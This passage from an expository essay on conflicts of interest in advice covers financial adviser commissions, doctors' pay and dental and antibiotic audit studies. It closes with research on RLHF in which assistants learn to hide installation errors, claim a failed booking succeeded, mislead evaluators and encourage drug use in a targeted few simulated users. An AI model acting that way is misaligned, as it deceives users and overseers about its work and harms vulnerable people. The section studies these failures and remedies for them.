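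The advisers then chose a gamble for themselves, with no bonus. Just under 10% of the control group took the riskiest one, and those who had been offered the bonus earlier were almost three times as likely to take it. When the advisers advised a second client, again without a bonus, 30% of those who had been offered one earlier recommended the riskiest gamble, compared with almost nobody in the control group. Chen and Gesche's explanation is that people don't like to think of themselves as corruptible, so they persuade themselves that the advice they were paid to give was good.

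If a single small bonus can do this, years of commissions might too. The Canadian advisers' own portfolios show that they believed their advice, but they might not have believed it if they had been paid differently. A ban on commissions could therefore take years to have its full effect, as advisers who trained under the old system retire.

### What happened after cuts and bans

In 2013, Israel cut the commissions for distributing mutual funds by different amounts for different types of fund. Sokolinski (2022), in *Regulating Commission-Based Financial Advice*, used those differences to estimate the effect of the cuts. The funds' expenses fell substantially and investors put more money into them. The increase in investment was 35% larger for funds whose investors were sensitive to price. Sokolinski attributes this to price competition, so the study shows that clients got cheaper products,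 but it doesn't show whether they got better advice.

In Switzerland, banning one kind of payment made another conflict of interest worse. The Federal Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that banks managing a client's portfolio could not earn commissions from the makers of the products they bought for it. Schaub and Straumann (2023), in *Financial advisors' conflicts of interest may merely be shifted*, examined more than 20,000 portfolios from 2010 to 2020. After the ruling, banks put more of their clients' money into the banks' own funds and structured products, from which they could still profit. These often performed worse than the alternatives, and clients' risk-adjusted returns fell.

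The UK and the Netherlands both banned commissions on investment advice in 2013, and interest groups still disagree about the results. *The Case for Banning Commissions* (2019), by the European consumer organization BEUC, argues that the bans reduced conflicts of interest and led advisers to offer cheaper products. *Improving consumer engagement with financial services*, by the economics consultancy Oxera, replies that much of this is unproven. For example, the Dutch ban was part of a package of measures, so its effect is hard to isolate.

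The main worry is that clients who must pay a visible fee will go without advice. Spickers and Jochem, who are studying the Dutch ban at the University of Amsterdam, cite industry reports that fewer households sought advice after the ban. But the German science news service idw reports that researchers in Regensburg compared countries and found that bans had no significant effect on how much households save. Households could save as much as before but invest their savings less well, so this finding doesn't settle whether they are worse off without the advice.

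In September 2009, a German online bank gave clients the option of paying it 0.7% to 1% of their portfolio each year. In return, it waived the sales charge on mutual funds, which averaged 2%, and passed on any commissions it received from fund companies. Meyer, Uhr and colleagues (2023), in *Switching from commissions on mutual funds to flat-fees*, compared 699 advised clients who switched with similar clients who did not. Over the next three years, the switchers' risk-adjusted returns before fees improved by 3.5 percentage points a year relative to the others. The switchers also asked for more advice and were at least 38% more likely to follow it.

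Less biased advice can't explain this, because the bank's advisers earned much the same salary whichever scheme the client used, took calls from both groups at random and recommended similar products to each. Meyer and colleagues think the switchers trusted the same advice more once the bank no longer profited from each fund sale. But these clients had chosen to switch and were more financially sophisticated to begin with, so they may have been planning to invest more carefully anyway. Matching them with similar clients can't fully rule that out. Meyer and colleagues say their results don't make a case for banning commissions, since nobody knows how the clients who stayed with commissions would have reacted to losing them.

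### What commissions may pay for

Commissions can also encourage advisers to learn about products. In *How (not) to pay for advice* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2012), this happens when clients are wary of the adviser's motives. Banning or capping commissions may then leave advisers with too little reason to find out which product suits each client. If clients naively assume the advice is unbiased, high commissions instead become a way to exploit them.

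A similar effect appears in the running example if the adviser has a 10% share in the client's payoff and must investigate to learn whether the product suits the client. Without a commission, investigating is worth only 0.03 to the adviser, as before. With a commission of 0.04 per sale, an adviser who investigates and reports honestly expects 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.112. One who doesn't investigate expects 0.07, whether by saying "don't buy" or by saying "buy" to a client who trusts the recommendation. Investigating is now worth 0.042, because the commission has made the adviser unsure which recommendation would pay better.

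A larger commission weakens this effect. At 0.057, investigating is again worth only 0.03 to the adviser, and at 0.10 it is worth nothing, because telling every client to buy has the same expected payoff. The argument therefore supports small commissions for advisers who already have some stake in the client's outcome. It does little to justify the Indian commissions or the extra fee on JPMorgan's worse bond, where the broker could see which bond paid more without doing any research.

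A stronger argument for commissions is that they give people with modest savings access to advice. Mullainathan and colleagues found that advisers who billed by the hour were often unavailable to such clients or charged several hundred dollars for a first visit. Commissions are not necessarily cheaper. At the German bank, the average sales charge on a €50,000 purchase of funds was €1,000, but clients never had to decide whether the advice was worth that much.

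Boehm studies the effects of banning commissions on annuities. A ban removes the distortion that commissions cause, but it also forces some retirees to choose without advice. It raises prices too, because more of the remaining buyers expect to live long and so cost insurers more. Boehm estimates that these harms cancel out the benefits. Bhattacharya and colleagues report results more encouraging for regulation, but they studied a duty that left commissions legal.

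### Telling clients about the conflict

Regulators often require advisers to disclose their commissions rather than give them up. In theory, disclosure protects a naive client but doesn't make the advice more informative. In the running example, a client who takes every recommendation at face value always buys when the adviser is on pure commission, for an expected payoff of 0.3. Once the client understands the commission, they ignore the advice and get 0.7, the same as with no adviser.

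Real clients may gain even less than this. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh and paired them as advisers and clients. Each client chose between two prize lotteries, one of which 98% of people had preferred in an earlier test. In most pairs, the adviser would get a prize draw only if the client chose the worse lottery. Some of these advisers had to tell the client about this incentive in writing, and the others were not allowed to mention it.

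| | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers who recommended the worse lottery | 7% | 77% | 88% |
| Clients who chose the worse lottery | 7% | 42% | 76% |

Clients could see the full list of prizes, so a lack of information doesn't explain their bad choices. Those who received the disclosure trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it. They knew the adviser would lose a prize if they turned down the recommendation, so turning it down felt like refusing a favour. The difference between 77% and 88% among the advisers may have been due to chance, but the difference among the clients was too large to be explained that way.

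The pressure was weaker when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, when the client could decide in private, and when the client could change their mind later. A regulator could require these conditions, for instance by giving clients a period in which to cancel. Inderst and Ottaviani's *Financial Advice* (2012) considers cancellation rules, along with mandatory disclosure and bans on commissions.

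Disclosure can also affect the adviser. Sah and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore in which advisers who had disclosed a conflict gave more biased advice, perhaps because they felt the warning had freed them to give it. Clients discounted the advice, but inconsistently and by too little.

From July 2010, India's insurance regulator required agents to disclose their commissions on investment-linked policies. Anagol and colleagues compared visits to agents shortly before and after the change. Agents became much less likely to recommend these policies, but instead recommended whole life policies, which paid higher commissions that they didn't have to disclose. As with the Swiss ban, the rule covered only some of the advisers' gains, and advisers steered clients towards products it didn't cover.

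### The rules in late 2026

The UK has banned advisers from taking commissions from the sellers of investment products since 2013. The EU's ban is narrower and, with limited exceptions, covers portfolio management and advice that a firm describes as independent (IEU Monitoring, 2024). Other firms may keep commissions designed to improve the service to the client. Lenz & Staehelin's *Swiss Supreme Court clarifies the legal regime applicable to retrocessions* notes that some member states go further, such as the Netherlands with its own ban.

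The European Commission considered an EU-wide ban on commissions but dropped the idea in April 2023, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission drops ban on broker inducements*. The Retail Investment Strategy instead sets new tests for when firms may accept commissions. Member states may still impose their own bans, although Criscione's *Incoming EU standards* reports that the final text limits their freedom to do so. EU governments endorsed the text in June 2026 (Matheson, *The Retail Investment Strategy*, 2026). Most of it will apply only 30 months after official publication, which the law firm Linklaters expected in the last quarter of 2026 at the earliest, so the existing rules will govern most advice until about 2029.

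Commissions remain legal in the US. Since 2020, brokers have had to follow the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest. Mondaq's *Regulation Best Interest* explains that the proposed version required firms to either eliminate conflicts arising from financial incentives or disclose and mitigate them.

Advice on workplace pensions and retirement accounts comes under a separate law. In March 2026, the US Department of Labor removed a 2024 rule that extended fiduciary duty to more advisers, after federal courts in Texas struck it down. The change took effect on April 20 and restored a five-part test from 1975. *DOL Vacates 2024 Definition of an Investment Advice Fiduciary* (2026), from the International Foundation of Employee Benefit Plans, reports that the department has no current plans for a replacement rule. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOL Restores Prior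 401(k) Test After Biden Rule Axed*, the 1975 test treats an adviser as a fiduciary only if they advise regularly and both sides agree that the advice will be the main basis for the client's decisions. A salesperson who gives someone one-time advice about moving their retirement savings into an annuity may therefore owe no fiduciary duty under this law.

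## How doctors are paid and what they recommend

Doctors, like brokers, often earn money from an option they recommend. Their advice can be easier to judge than a broker's, because clinical guidelines may already specify whether particular test results call for treatment. In some experiments, researchers removed a doctor's financial stake partway through a consultation by having the visitor say that they would buy any medicine elsewhere.

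### What each form of pay rewards

Cochrane's *Payment methods for healthcare providers in outpatient healthcare settings*, a 2021 review of 27 studies, distinguishes four main forms of pay, which health systems often combine.

| Form of pay | What earns the doctor money | Likely push on a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Fee-for-service | Each service | Towards more treatment |
| Capitation | Each registered patient | Towards less treatment, and towards healthier patients |
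| Salary | Time at work | Towards whatever takes least effort |
| Pay for performance | Particular tasks or targets | Towards whatever the scheme counts |

Fee-for-service resembles the commission in the running example, since the doctor earns more if the patient accepts treatment, whether or not it helps. Capitation gives the doctor a reason to recommend less treatment, because the doctor gets the same sum either way but has to provide any treatment the patient accepts. Wagenschieber and Blunck (2024) point out in *Impact of reimbursement systems on patient care* that under a salary, which is a flat fee, the quality of the advice depends on the doctor's own motivation. They add that fixed payments can encourage prevention, since a healthy patient needs less work later.

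The way doctors are paid can affect how they talk with patients as well as what they recommend. Van Dulmen (2000), in *Physician reimbursement and the medical encounter*, notes that doctors who are paid by fee have a financial interest in talking less and ordering more tests. Carefully explaining why a child needs no treatment takes time and may earn the doctor nothing.

### Changes in fees and changes in care

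People respond to these incentives in the laboratory much as theory predicts. *Looking inside the lab*, a review of 56 papers, describes an experiment by Brosig-Koch and colleagues in which participants playing doctors gave too much treatment under fee-for-service and too little under capitation.

Evidence from medical practice is harder to interpret. In a 1987 trial, *Physician Reimbursement by Salary or Fee-for-Service*, Hickson, Altemeier and Perrin compared doctors paid a fee for each service with doctors paid a salary. Cochrane reports that doctors paid by fee may see more patients who are well, which might mean they provide more unnecessary services. But doctors also use check-ups to vaccinate healthy children and notice problems early, so the extra visits could have been useful. Cochrane rates this evidence as low-certainty.

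A much larger test came in 1997, when Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, merged the areas it used to adjust doctors' fees for local costs. Merging 210 areas into 89 generally raised fees in rural places and lowered them in cities. Clemens and Gottlieb (2014), in *Do Physicians’ Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?*, found that where fees rose by 2%, doctors provided about 3% more care.

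The response was strongest for relatively optional procedures such as cataract surgery, and small for dialysis and cancer procedures. This fits the earlier result that an adviser with both a commission and a share in the client's outcome gives bad advice only when the client's possible loss is small enough. A doctor who cares even slightly about patients won't recommend unnecessary dialysis for a modest fee, but may recommend a cataract operation that could have waited.

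Among patients with heart disease, Clemens and Gottlieb found that the extra care had no significant effect on deaths, hospital admissions or heart attacks, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule out an effect. Medicare's records also show only what doctors did, not what they recommended. A doctor earning a higher fee might have persuaded more patients to have cataract surgery, or might have made room for patients who already wanted it.

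There is less evidence that capitation leads doctors to withhold care. *Prepayment with office-based physicians in publicly funded programs* reports an experiment with US children on Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, that randomly assigned doctors to either capitation or visit fees at twice the usual rate. It found that capitation had no adverse effect on the number of primary care visits. *Prepaid Group Practice Effects on the Utilization of Medical Services* (Valdez, Ware and Manning, 1989) compared children in prepaid and fee-for-service plans and concluded that the results didn't strongly favour either. Conrad, Maynard and colleagues found no significant relationship between how primary care doctors were paid and how much care their patients used. The patients' age, sex and insurance benefits mattered more.

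### What doctors told undercover patients

To separate advice from treatment, researchers need to know what the doctor recommended before the patient decided. In *Insurance coverage and agency problems in doctor prescriptions*, Lu (2014) recorded such recommendations in Beijing in 2010. Lu and an assistant visited doctors at top-rated hospitals, posing as relatives of a patient who lived elsewhere. Hospitals could sell drugs at 15% above the wholesale price, and doctors' bonuses often depended on hospital revenue.

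Each visitor told the doctor either that they would buy the medicines at the hospital or that the patient would buy them at a local shop. The hospital's registration desk had recorded the patient as having either generous government insurance or no insurance. Lu assigned the four combinations at random, with 49 visits for each. In about half the visits, the patient's test results showed slightly raised triglycerides, a type of blood fat, at a level where guidelines advised against drugs.

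| Patient | Place of purchase | Average monthly cost of drugs for diabetes and high blood pressure (yuan) | Doctors who prescribed the unneeded triglyceride drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured | Hospital | 425 | 64% |
| Uninsured | Hospital | 299 | 40% |
| Insured | Elsewhere | 325 | 28% |
| Uninsured | Elsewhere | 307 | 40% |

Insurance made a significant difference to what doctors prescribed only when the hospital would sell the drugs. If doctors had chosen better drugs for insured patients out of kindness, they would have done so wherever the patients bought them. Lu suggests that doctors avoided expensive prescriptions for uninsured patients because those patients might then buy nothing. Even when they had nothing to gain, about a third of doctors prescribed the triglyceride drug, so financial incentives explain only some of the bad advice.

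The experiment was small. Currie, Lin and Meng (2012), in *Using Audit Studies to Test for Physician Induced Demand*, criticized an earlier version of the study because it used only two visitors, one of them Lu, and the two sometimes saw the same doctor within a week of each other. They say the results are no longer statistically significant without those visits.

In their own experiment, five trained students went to each hospital and reported the same mild flu-like symptoms, which didn't call for antibiotics. Doctors prescribed antibiotics to 63.3% of the students who followed the basic script. The other students each changed the script in one of four ways.

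| Change to the script | Fall in antibiotic prescribing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Gives the doctor a small gift, such as a pen | 13.3 |
| Shows knowledge of when antibiotics are appropriate | 20.0 |
| Says they will buy any drugs elsewhere | 51.6 |
| Shows knowledge and will buy elsewhere | 55.0 |

Ensuring that doctors earned nothing from the sale therefore cut unnecessary prescriptions by about four fifths. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* cites a larger fall in the group's work, from 85% to 14%.

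Doctors who thought antibiotics were good for the patient, or that the patient wanted them, should have become more willing to prescribe them after receiving a gift. Instead, prescribing fell, and Currie and colleagues conclude that the doctors mostly knew the drugs were inappropriate. These doctors seem to have needed a different incentive, whereas the Canadian financial advisers who bought expensive funds for themselves needed better information.

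Students who removed the incentive by saying they would buy elsewhere received significantly worse service. Like an adviser on a flat fee, a doctor with nothing to gain from the sale had less reason to make an effort.

These experiments mainly measured prescriptions, which show what a doctor recommended but not the reasons given. Currie, Lin and Zhang, in *Patient Knowledge and Antibiotic Abuse*, also recorded what doctors explained. Two students with identical symptoms visited the same doctor, and one asked a question that showed knowledge of antibiotics. That student received fewer antibiotics and more information about side effects, but the consultation was less pleasant. Doctors evidently knew about the side effects but did not mention them to the other student.

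### Fillings that a patient didn't need

For *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2017), Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent one man with the same X-ray to 180 randomly chosen Swiss dentists and recorded their recommendations, without having them treat him. He had slight decay limited to the enamel. Under Swiss guidelines such decay should not be filled, and four independent dentists agreed that his should not be. Fifty of the dentists (28%) recommended at least one filling, at an average cost of about $550.

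Those 50 dentists each recommended between one and six fillings, naming 13 different teeth in all. Such variety suggests that some of them misread the X-ray, but error doesn't easily explain why dentists with more free time gave worse advice. For each extra day patients had to wait for an appointment, the chance of an unnecessary recommendation fell by more than one percentage point. A dentist with free time earns extra from a filling, while a fully booked dentist would have to give up other paid work to do it. Another possible explanation is that worse dentists attract fewer patients and so have more free time.

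The man sometimes told the dentist that he had sent his X-ray to an online service for another opinion. This made no significant difference to the advice, whereas the Indian insurance agents gave better advice to visitors who had spoken to a competitor, and Chinese doctors prescribed fewer antibiotics to informed patients. Gottschalk and colleagues point out that patients can learn a general rule about antibiotics and flu but have no comparable rule for interpreting their own X-rays. The man's appearance had more effect than the second opinion, and The Journalist's Resource reports that dentists were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend unnecessary treatment when he wore a hoodie and trainers than when he wore a suit.

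### Surgery as a persuasion problem

In *Physicians as Persuaders*, Xiang (2019) fitted Kamenica and Gentzkow's model of persuasion to insurance claims from a Chinese city. In the model, the doctor knows how much a patient would benefit from surgery, while the patient knows only the range of likely benefits. The doctor cares about the patient but also earns more from surgery. The patient knows about this bias and accepts surgery only if the average benefit among patients who receive the same advice at least equals the cost.

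Suppose the benefit of surgery is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the expense and discomfort of surgery together outweigh any benefit below 0.8. A doctor with no financial stake recommends it to the 20% of patients whose benefit exceeds 0.8. If the extra pay is worth 0.1 to the doctor, the cutoff falls to 0.7. If it is worth 0.3, the doctor would prefer a cutoff of 0.5, but patients would refuse because the average benefit above that cutoff is only 0.75. The lowest cutoff they accept is 0.6, at which 40% have surgery and half of those would be better off without it.

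More generous insurance makes this worse. If it reduces the patient's cost to 0.7, patients will accept a cutoff of 0.4. The share who should have surgery rises from 20% to 30%, and so does the share who have it only because the doctor steers them into it.

Xiang studied neck arthritis, for which surgery is usually optional. Doctors received a bonus of about 20% of the revenue they generated. After a policy change widened the price gap between surgery and other treatment, doctors operated nearly three times as often, with no clear effect on readmissions within 30 days. The effect on surgery was 1.5 times as large for patients with better insurance.

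In the fitted model, doctors give the same weight to $1 of their own pay as to $8 of the patient's costs. They act as if they bore 12.5% of those costs themselves, so a $100 bonus outweighs any cost to the patient below $800. About 8% of patients had surgery, and almost half of them would have refused it if they had known what the doctor knew. Removing the doctor's financial incentive would have led to the same treatment decisions as fully informing the patient.

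For 73% of doctors, the patient's scepticism limited the number of operations. In the model, when these doctors recommend surgery, their patients are exactly indifferent between having it and declining it, so on average they gain nothing from the advice, like the client under the 60% policy.

The claims data don't record what doctors said, so the estimate of misdirection depends on the model. The model assumes that patients understand their doctor's incentives and apply Bayes's rule, whereas more trusting patients would have been easier to mislead. Xiang did test the model's predictions about treatment. The model predicted that letting doctors keep all the revenue they generated would raise surgery rates by 18% for less insured patients and 23% for better insured ones. When another Chinese region made this change in 2016, surgery in randomly selected departments rose by 21%.

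### Payments from drug companies

A drug company can influence a recommendation without paying for each prescription. In *Physician industry interactions persuasion and welfare*, Chatterji estimates that the average payment to a doctor raises prescribing of the company's drug by 73%. Companies may choose to pay doctors who already like their products, so the estimate is based on changes in payments that arose for other reasons, such as new conflict-of-interest policies at hospitals in the region.

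The increase alone doesn't show that patients were harmed, because a company representative may also tell a doctor about a useful drug. In Chatterji's model, payments reduce the total benefit to society unless they are closely enough linked to useful information or to medical gains that demand for the drug doesn't reflect.

Doctors may not notice the influence. Currie and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Dieperink and Drogemuller in which use of a drug tripled after its maker sponsored a teaching session at a hospital. When asked later, the doctors couldn't remember who had sponsored it. A rule that relies on doctors to tell patients about conflicts of interest would miss cases like this. The company's payment records would be more reliable.

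### Paying for results

Pay for performance is the closest medicine usually comes to rewarding an adviser for *realized utility*, meaning how good the outcome was for the person, but most schemes reward something easier to measure, such as vaccinating a child. Cochrane found that performance pay probably raises the share of children with up-to-date vaccinations by about 27%, and may raise prescribing of recommended blood pressure drugs by 7%. The evidence was too weak to show whether patients' blood pressure improved.

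In separate studies, paying a higher fee had a similar effect, raising vaccination by about 25%. One randomized trial also found that the improvement didn't last after the extra payments stopped.

Wagenschieber and Blunck combined 34 reviews covering 971 studies, many of which looked at large programmes in the US and Europe. They concluded that fee-for-service and schemes that reward quality had the most positive effects on care. But they counted greater use of healthcare as an improvement, which favours fee-for-service whether or not the extra services help. Results for hospital readmissions under performance pay were mixed.

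It is difficult to pay doctors for outcomes because outcomes also depend on a patient's other illnesses and living conditions. Suppose a surgeon earns $1,000 for each patient who is alive a year after an operation and loses $9,000 for each who has died. A frail patient has an 80% chance of surviving the year with the operation and a 60% chance without it. The surgeon expects to lose $1,000 by operating, since 0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 9,000 = −1,000. The surgeon loses nothing by advising against the operation, although forgoing it lowers the patient's chance of survival by 20 percentage points.

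The incentive is perverse because the scheme counts only patients who have the operation. If the same payments applied to everyone who came for advice, the surgeon would expect to lose $1,000 by operating on the frail patient and $3,000 by not operating, and so would recommend the operation. But the surgeon would still prefer this patient to go to another hospital.

*Risk adjustment* compensates doctors for taking patients who are likely to do badly. If the surgeon received an extra $3,000 for each frail patient, whatever the patient then decided, the surgeon would expect to gain $2,000 by operating and nothing by not operating. This payment is the *k* in the earlier formula *cu* + *k*. Risk adjustment works only for risks the insurer can see. A surgeon who notices frailty that isn't in the patient's records still has a reason to turn the patient away. Surgeons who write the records also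 have a reason to exaggerate frailty.

Wagenschieber and Blunck report that some reviews found patient selection under performance pay and others found no evidence of it. They also found that selection was associated with *bundled payments*, which are fixed sums for a patient or a course of treatment. Doctors under these schemes seemed to favour some patients based on their social circumstances and other illnesses.

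Some reviews found that performance pay also led doctors to neglect unrewarded tasks and follow protocols at the expense of the individual patient's needs. Wu (2019), in *Physician agency in China*, describes doctors who had to reduce the share of medical spending that went on drugs. They prescribed fewer drugs, but they also lowered the share by providing more of everything else, and total spending stayed the same. This happened only with insured patients.

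Passing such incentives on to individual doctors may make the problem worse. *The effect of internal salary incentives based on insurance payment* reports an experiment in which patients benefited less when doctors' salaries depended more on what was left of the insurer's payment. It recommends combining a fixed salary with pay for the value of treatment, and warns against relying on flawed measures of performance.

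### What professional norms explain

In the Swiss experiment, 72% of the dentists did not recommend a filling, although all of them could have earned money by doing so. The patient would have found it hard to prove that a filling was unnecessary, so fear of discovery probably doesn't fully explain their restraint. In the laboratory experiment by Brosig-Koch and colleagues, medical students provided fewer services under fee-for-service than other students did. This suggests that medical training weakens the response to fees, or that the people who choose it are less responsive to begin with.

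Norms don't guarantee effort, however. In a study in India described by Gottschalk and colleagues, Das and colleagues sent test patients to doctors who worked in both public and private practice. The doctors gave better care in their private clinics on every measure. Their knowledge and training were the same in both places, so something about the private clinic, perhaps the need to attract paying patients, made them try harder. Unnecessary treatment was common in both settings.

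Incentives also seem to affect whether a doctor adds an unnecessary treatment more than whether they find the right one. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* draws this contrast between the Chinese antibiotic experiments and a study of tuberculosis care. A doctor who doesn't recognize a disease can't recommend the right treatment for it, however they are paid.

Swiss dentists must display their price level, but 60% of the practices visited in the experiment did not. Those that did were significantly less likely to recommend an unnecessary filling. Gottschalk and colleagues suggest that some dentists may be more inclined to follow rules, whether about prices or treatment. If so, forcing the others to display their prices would not necessarily improve their advice.

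## Training an AI assistant on how its advice turned out

The developer of an AI assistant rarely learns how the assistant's advice turned out, so it trains the assistant mostly on what people think of an answer when they read it. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer then trains the assistant to give answers that the second model scores highly. Some developers also use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ordinary conversations. Calibration training doesn't use human ratings, but it needs reference answers, which seldom exist for requests for advice.

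### What a rating measures

After reading a message *m*, the user assigns each state *s* a probability *b*(*s* | *m*) and plans an action *a*(*m*). If *u* is the user's utility, even a careful rating at that point can reflect only

*R*(*m*) = Σ *b*(*s* | *m*) *u*(*a*(*m*), *s*),

summed over all states. The user will actually get *u*(*a*(*m*), *s*\*), where *s*\* is the true state. Since *s*\* doesn't appear in *R*, a true answer and a false one earn the same rating if they leave the user with the same beliefs.

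Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove that with unlimited comparisons, RLHF favours whichever policy looks best to the evaluator. That policy is also the best one if the evaluator knows the assistant's exact policy and applies Bayes's rule. Training on ratings then works like giving the assistant a full share in the user's payoff, so full disclosure is optimal. But Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. Real evaluators have habits of interpretation, and training finds the answers that get the highest ratings from people with those habits.

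Suppose a user wants a television with 8K resolution, and the one they are considering has it with probability 0.3. Buying the television is worth 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't, and not buying is worth 0. The assistant knows whether it has 8K, and the user believes whatever the assistant says.

| Assistant's policy | Average rating on reading the answer | Average payoff to the user |
|---|---|---|
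| Tell the truth | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Always say it has 8K | 1 | −0.4 |

Training on ratings selects the second policy, and training on results selects the first.

### Why hiding an error message can pay

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an assistant installs software on a user's computer, and the user sees only a log. The assistant can run the installation normally, so that any error appears in the log, or add a command that keeps errors out of the log. If the installation succeeds, the log shows this either way.

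Suppose the installation succeeds half the time and success is worth 10 to the user. A failure is worth −4 if the user sees the error and −5 if the assistant hides it, because the user then takes longer to find the problem. When the log doesn't mention the program, the user thinks there is a 0.2 probability that the assistant hid a failure and a 0.8 probability that it never tried the installation, which is worth 0. The user therefore rates such a log at 0.2 × (−5) = −1.

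| | Rating after success | Rating after failure | Average rating | Average payoff to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors shown | 10 | −4 | 3 | 3 |
| Errors hidden | 10 | −1 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

Hiding errors gets the assistant better ratings as long as the user's suspicion is below 0.8. A user who knew that this assistant always tries would treat an empty log as proof of failure and rate it −5, just as a client who knows that an adviser has evidence treats the adviser's silence as bad news. When Lang and colleagues simulated their version of the example, the assistant switched from hiding errors to showing them at exactly the level of suspicion they had calculated.

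Too much suspicion can also lead users to reward detail they don't want. In another of their examples, a successful installation leaves no trace unless the assistant produces a long log that the user would rather not read. If the user suspects that silence means the assistant did nothing, the long log earns a higher rating. Lang and colleagues prove that when ratings and the user's interests favour different policies, the policy with the best ratings must make the evaluator overestimate its results more than the policy that best serves the user would, sacrifice real value so that the evaluator underestimates them less, or both. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees.

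A developer who knew what evaluators infer from each log could correct for those inferences. In four small tests where ordinary RLHF failed, training with this correction found the best policy three times, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. The correction can't always work. For example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the developer can't learn from ratings how much the user minds the suppression.

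### What models have learned from approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known evidence from human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs, then gave people three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. In the story test with a general-purpose reward model, training raised approval by 9.4 percentage points but hardly changed accuracy. People accepted 70.2% of wrong answers, up from 46.7% before training, and 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%.

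Later work has undermined these numbers. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model didn't receive the stories at all. The assistant therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and learned to be persuasive instead. When they supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. They also don't dispute that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

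The original study therefore provides little evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. But many people who ask for advice are in a similar position to its reward model, which hadn't seen the story. Someone who asks whether a symptom needs a doctor, for example, has to judge the answer without knowing the relevant facts.

Users' own ratings may be easier to exploit than those of paid evaluators, because the assistant learns something about the user from the conversation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), small open-weight models were trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. One model had to book tickets with a tool that failed, but the user couldn't see the failure. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to discourage the user from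 travelling. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking model stopped lying but discouraged travel more.

In another test, a chatbot acted as a therapist, and only 2% of its users would reward it for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. It learned to recognize these users and encourage the behaviour, while giving everyone else proper advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. An average over all users can therefore hide a disclosure policy that fails a few of them badly. All the users in this test were simulated, but Chandna and colleagues say that training on user feedback has since led production systems to mislead people too.

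### Rating advice in hindsight

One remedy is to ask for the rating after the results of the advice are known. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated results, because waiting for real ones would be slow and letting people suffer the consequences of bad advice would be unethical. A simulated user talks to the assistant and chooses an action. A separate model then predicts what happens, and the evaluator rates the advice after seeing the prediction.

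The predicting model never sees the conversation. If it assigns probability *w*(*s*) to each state, the rating reflects

*H*(*m*) = Σ *w*(*s*) *u*(*a*(*m*), *s*).

The message still affects the action, but it can't affect the predicted result of that action. An accurate prediction therefore gives the assistant close to a full share in the user's outcome. The assistant's aim then resembles the one in an *assistance game*, where a person and an assistant share a goal that only the person knows at first (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025, *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*).

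Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping advice. The assistant saw the prices and features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. The customer's payoff was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature. If the product had the feature, the payoff was the lowest price of any product with that feature divided by the price paid. The figures below are for the small model Llama-2-7B, with ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

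| Training | Customer's rating | Customer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, results predicted by a much larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, results predicted by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An average payoff of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that lacked what they needed.

Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people to shop with help from Llama-3-8B, a newer model trained in one of the two ways. Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy, and again after those who bought had learned whether the product met their requirements.

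| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average payoff | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have seen almost no difference between the two assistants. The purchases were imaginary, though, and the researchers supplied the requirements.

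Only buyers learned anything new before the second rating. If the assistant wrongly told a customer that no television had 8K, the customer would buy nothing, never discover the mistake and have no reason to lower the rating. Liang and colleagues also tried a version in which the evaluator saw all the relevant facts, including those about the products the customer didn't buy. This corrects the problem, but it requires a simulator that can predict the results of every option.

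*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that trains the model on the user's next message, without simulation. If a user complains, "I said YES or NO only", the method shows the complaint to the model and calculates how likely the model would now be to write each word of its original answer. Training then discourages the words that have become less likely. Users don't have to rate anything, but the model learns only from problems they notice and mention during the conversation. A user who believes a false report of a successful booking, for example, will probably thank the assistant instead of complaining.

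### Wrong, late and missing results

The assistant can't increase a simulator's errors by choosing its words, so they do less damage than a user's false beliefs, but it will still learn to give advice that suits the simulated world. The earlier bound for an approximate share applies with *c* = 1, so if the simulated payoff is always within 0.1 of the true one, a user who interprets the advice correctly loses at most 0.2.

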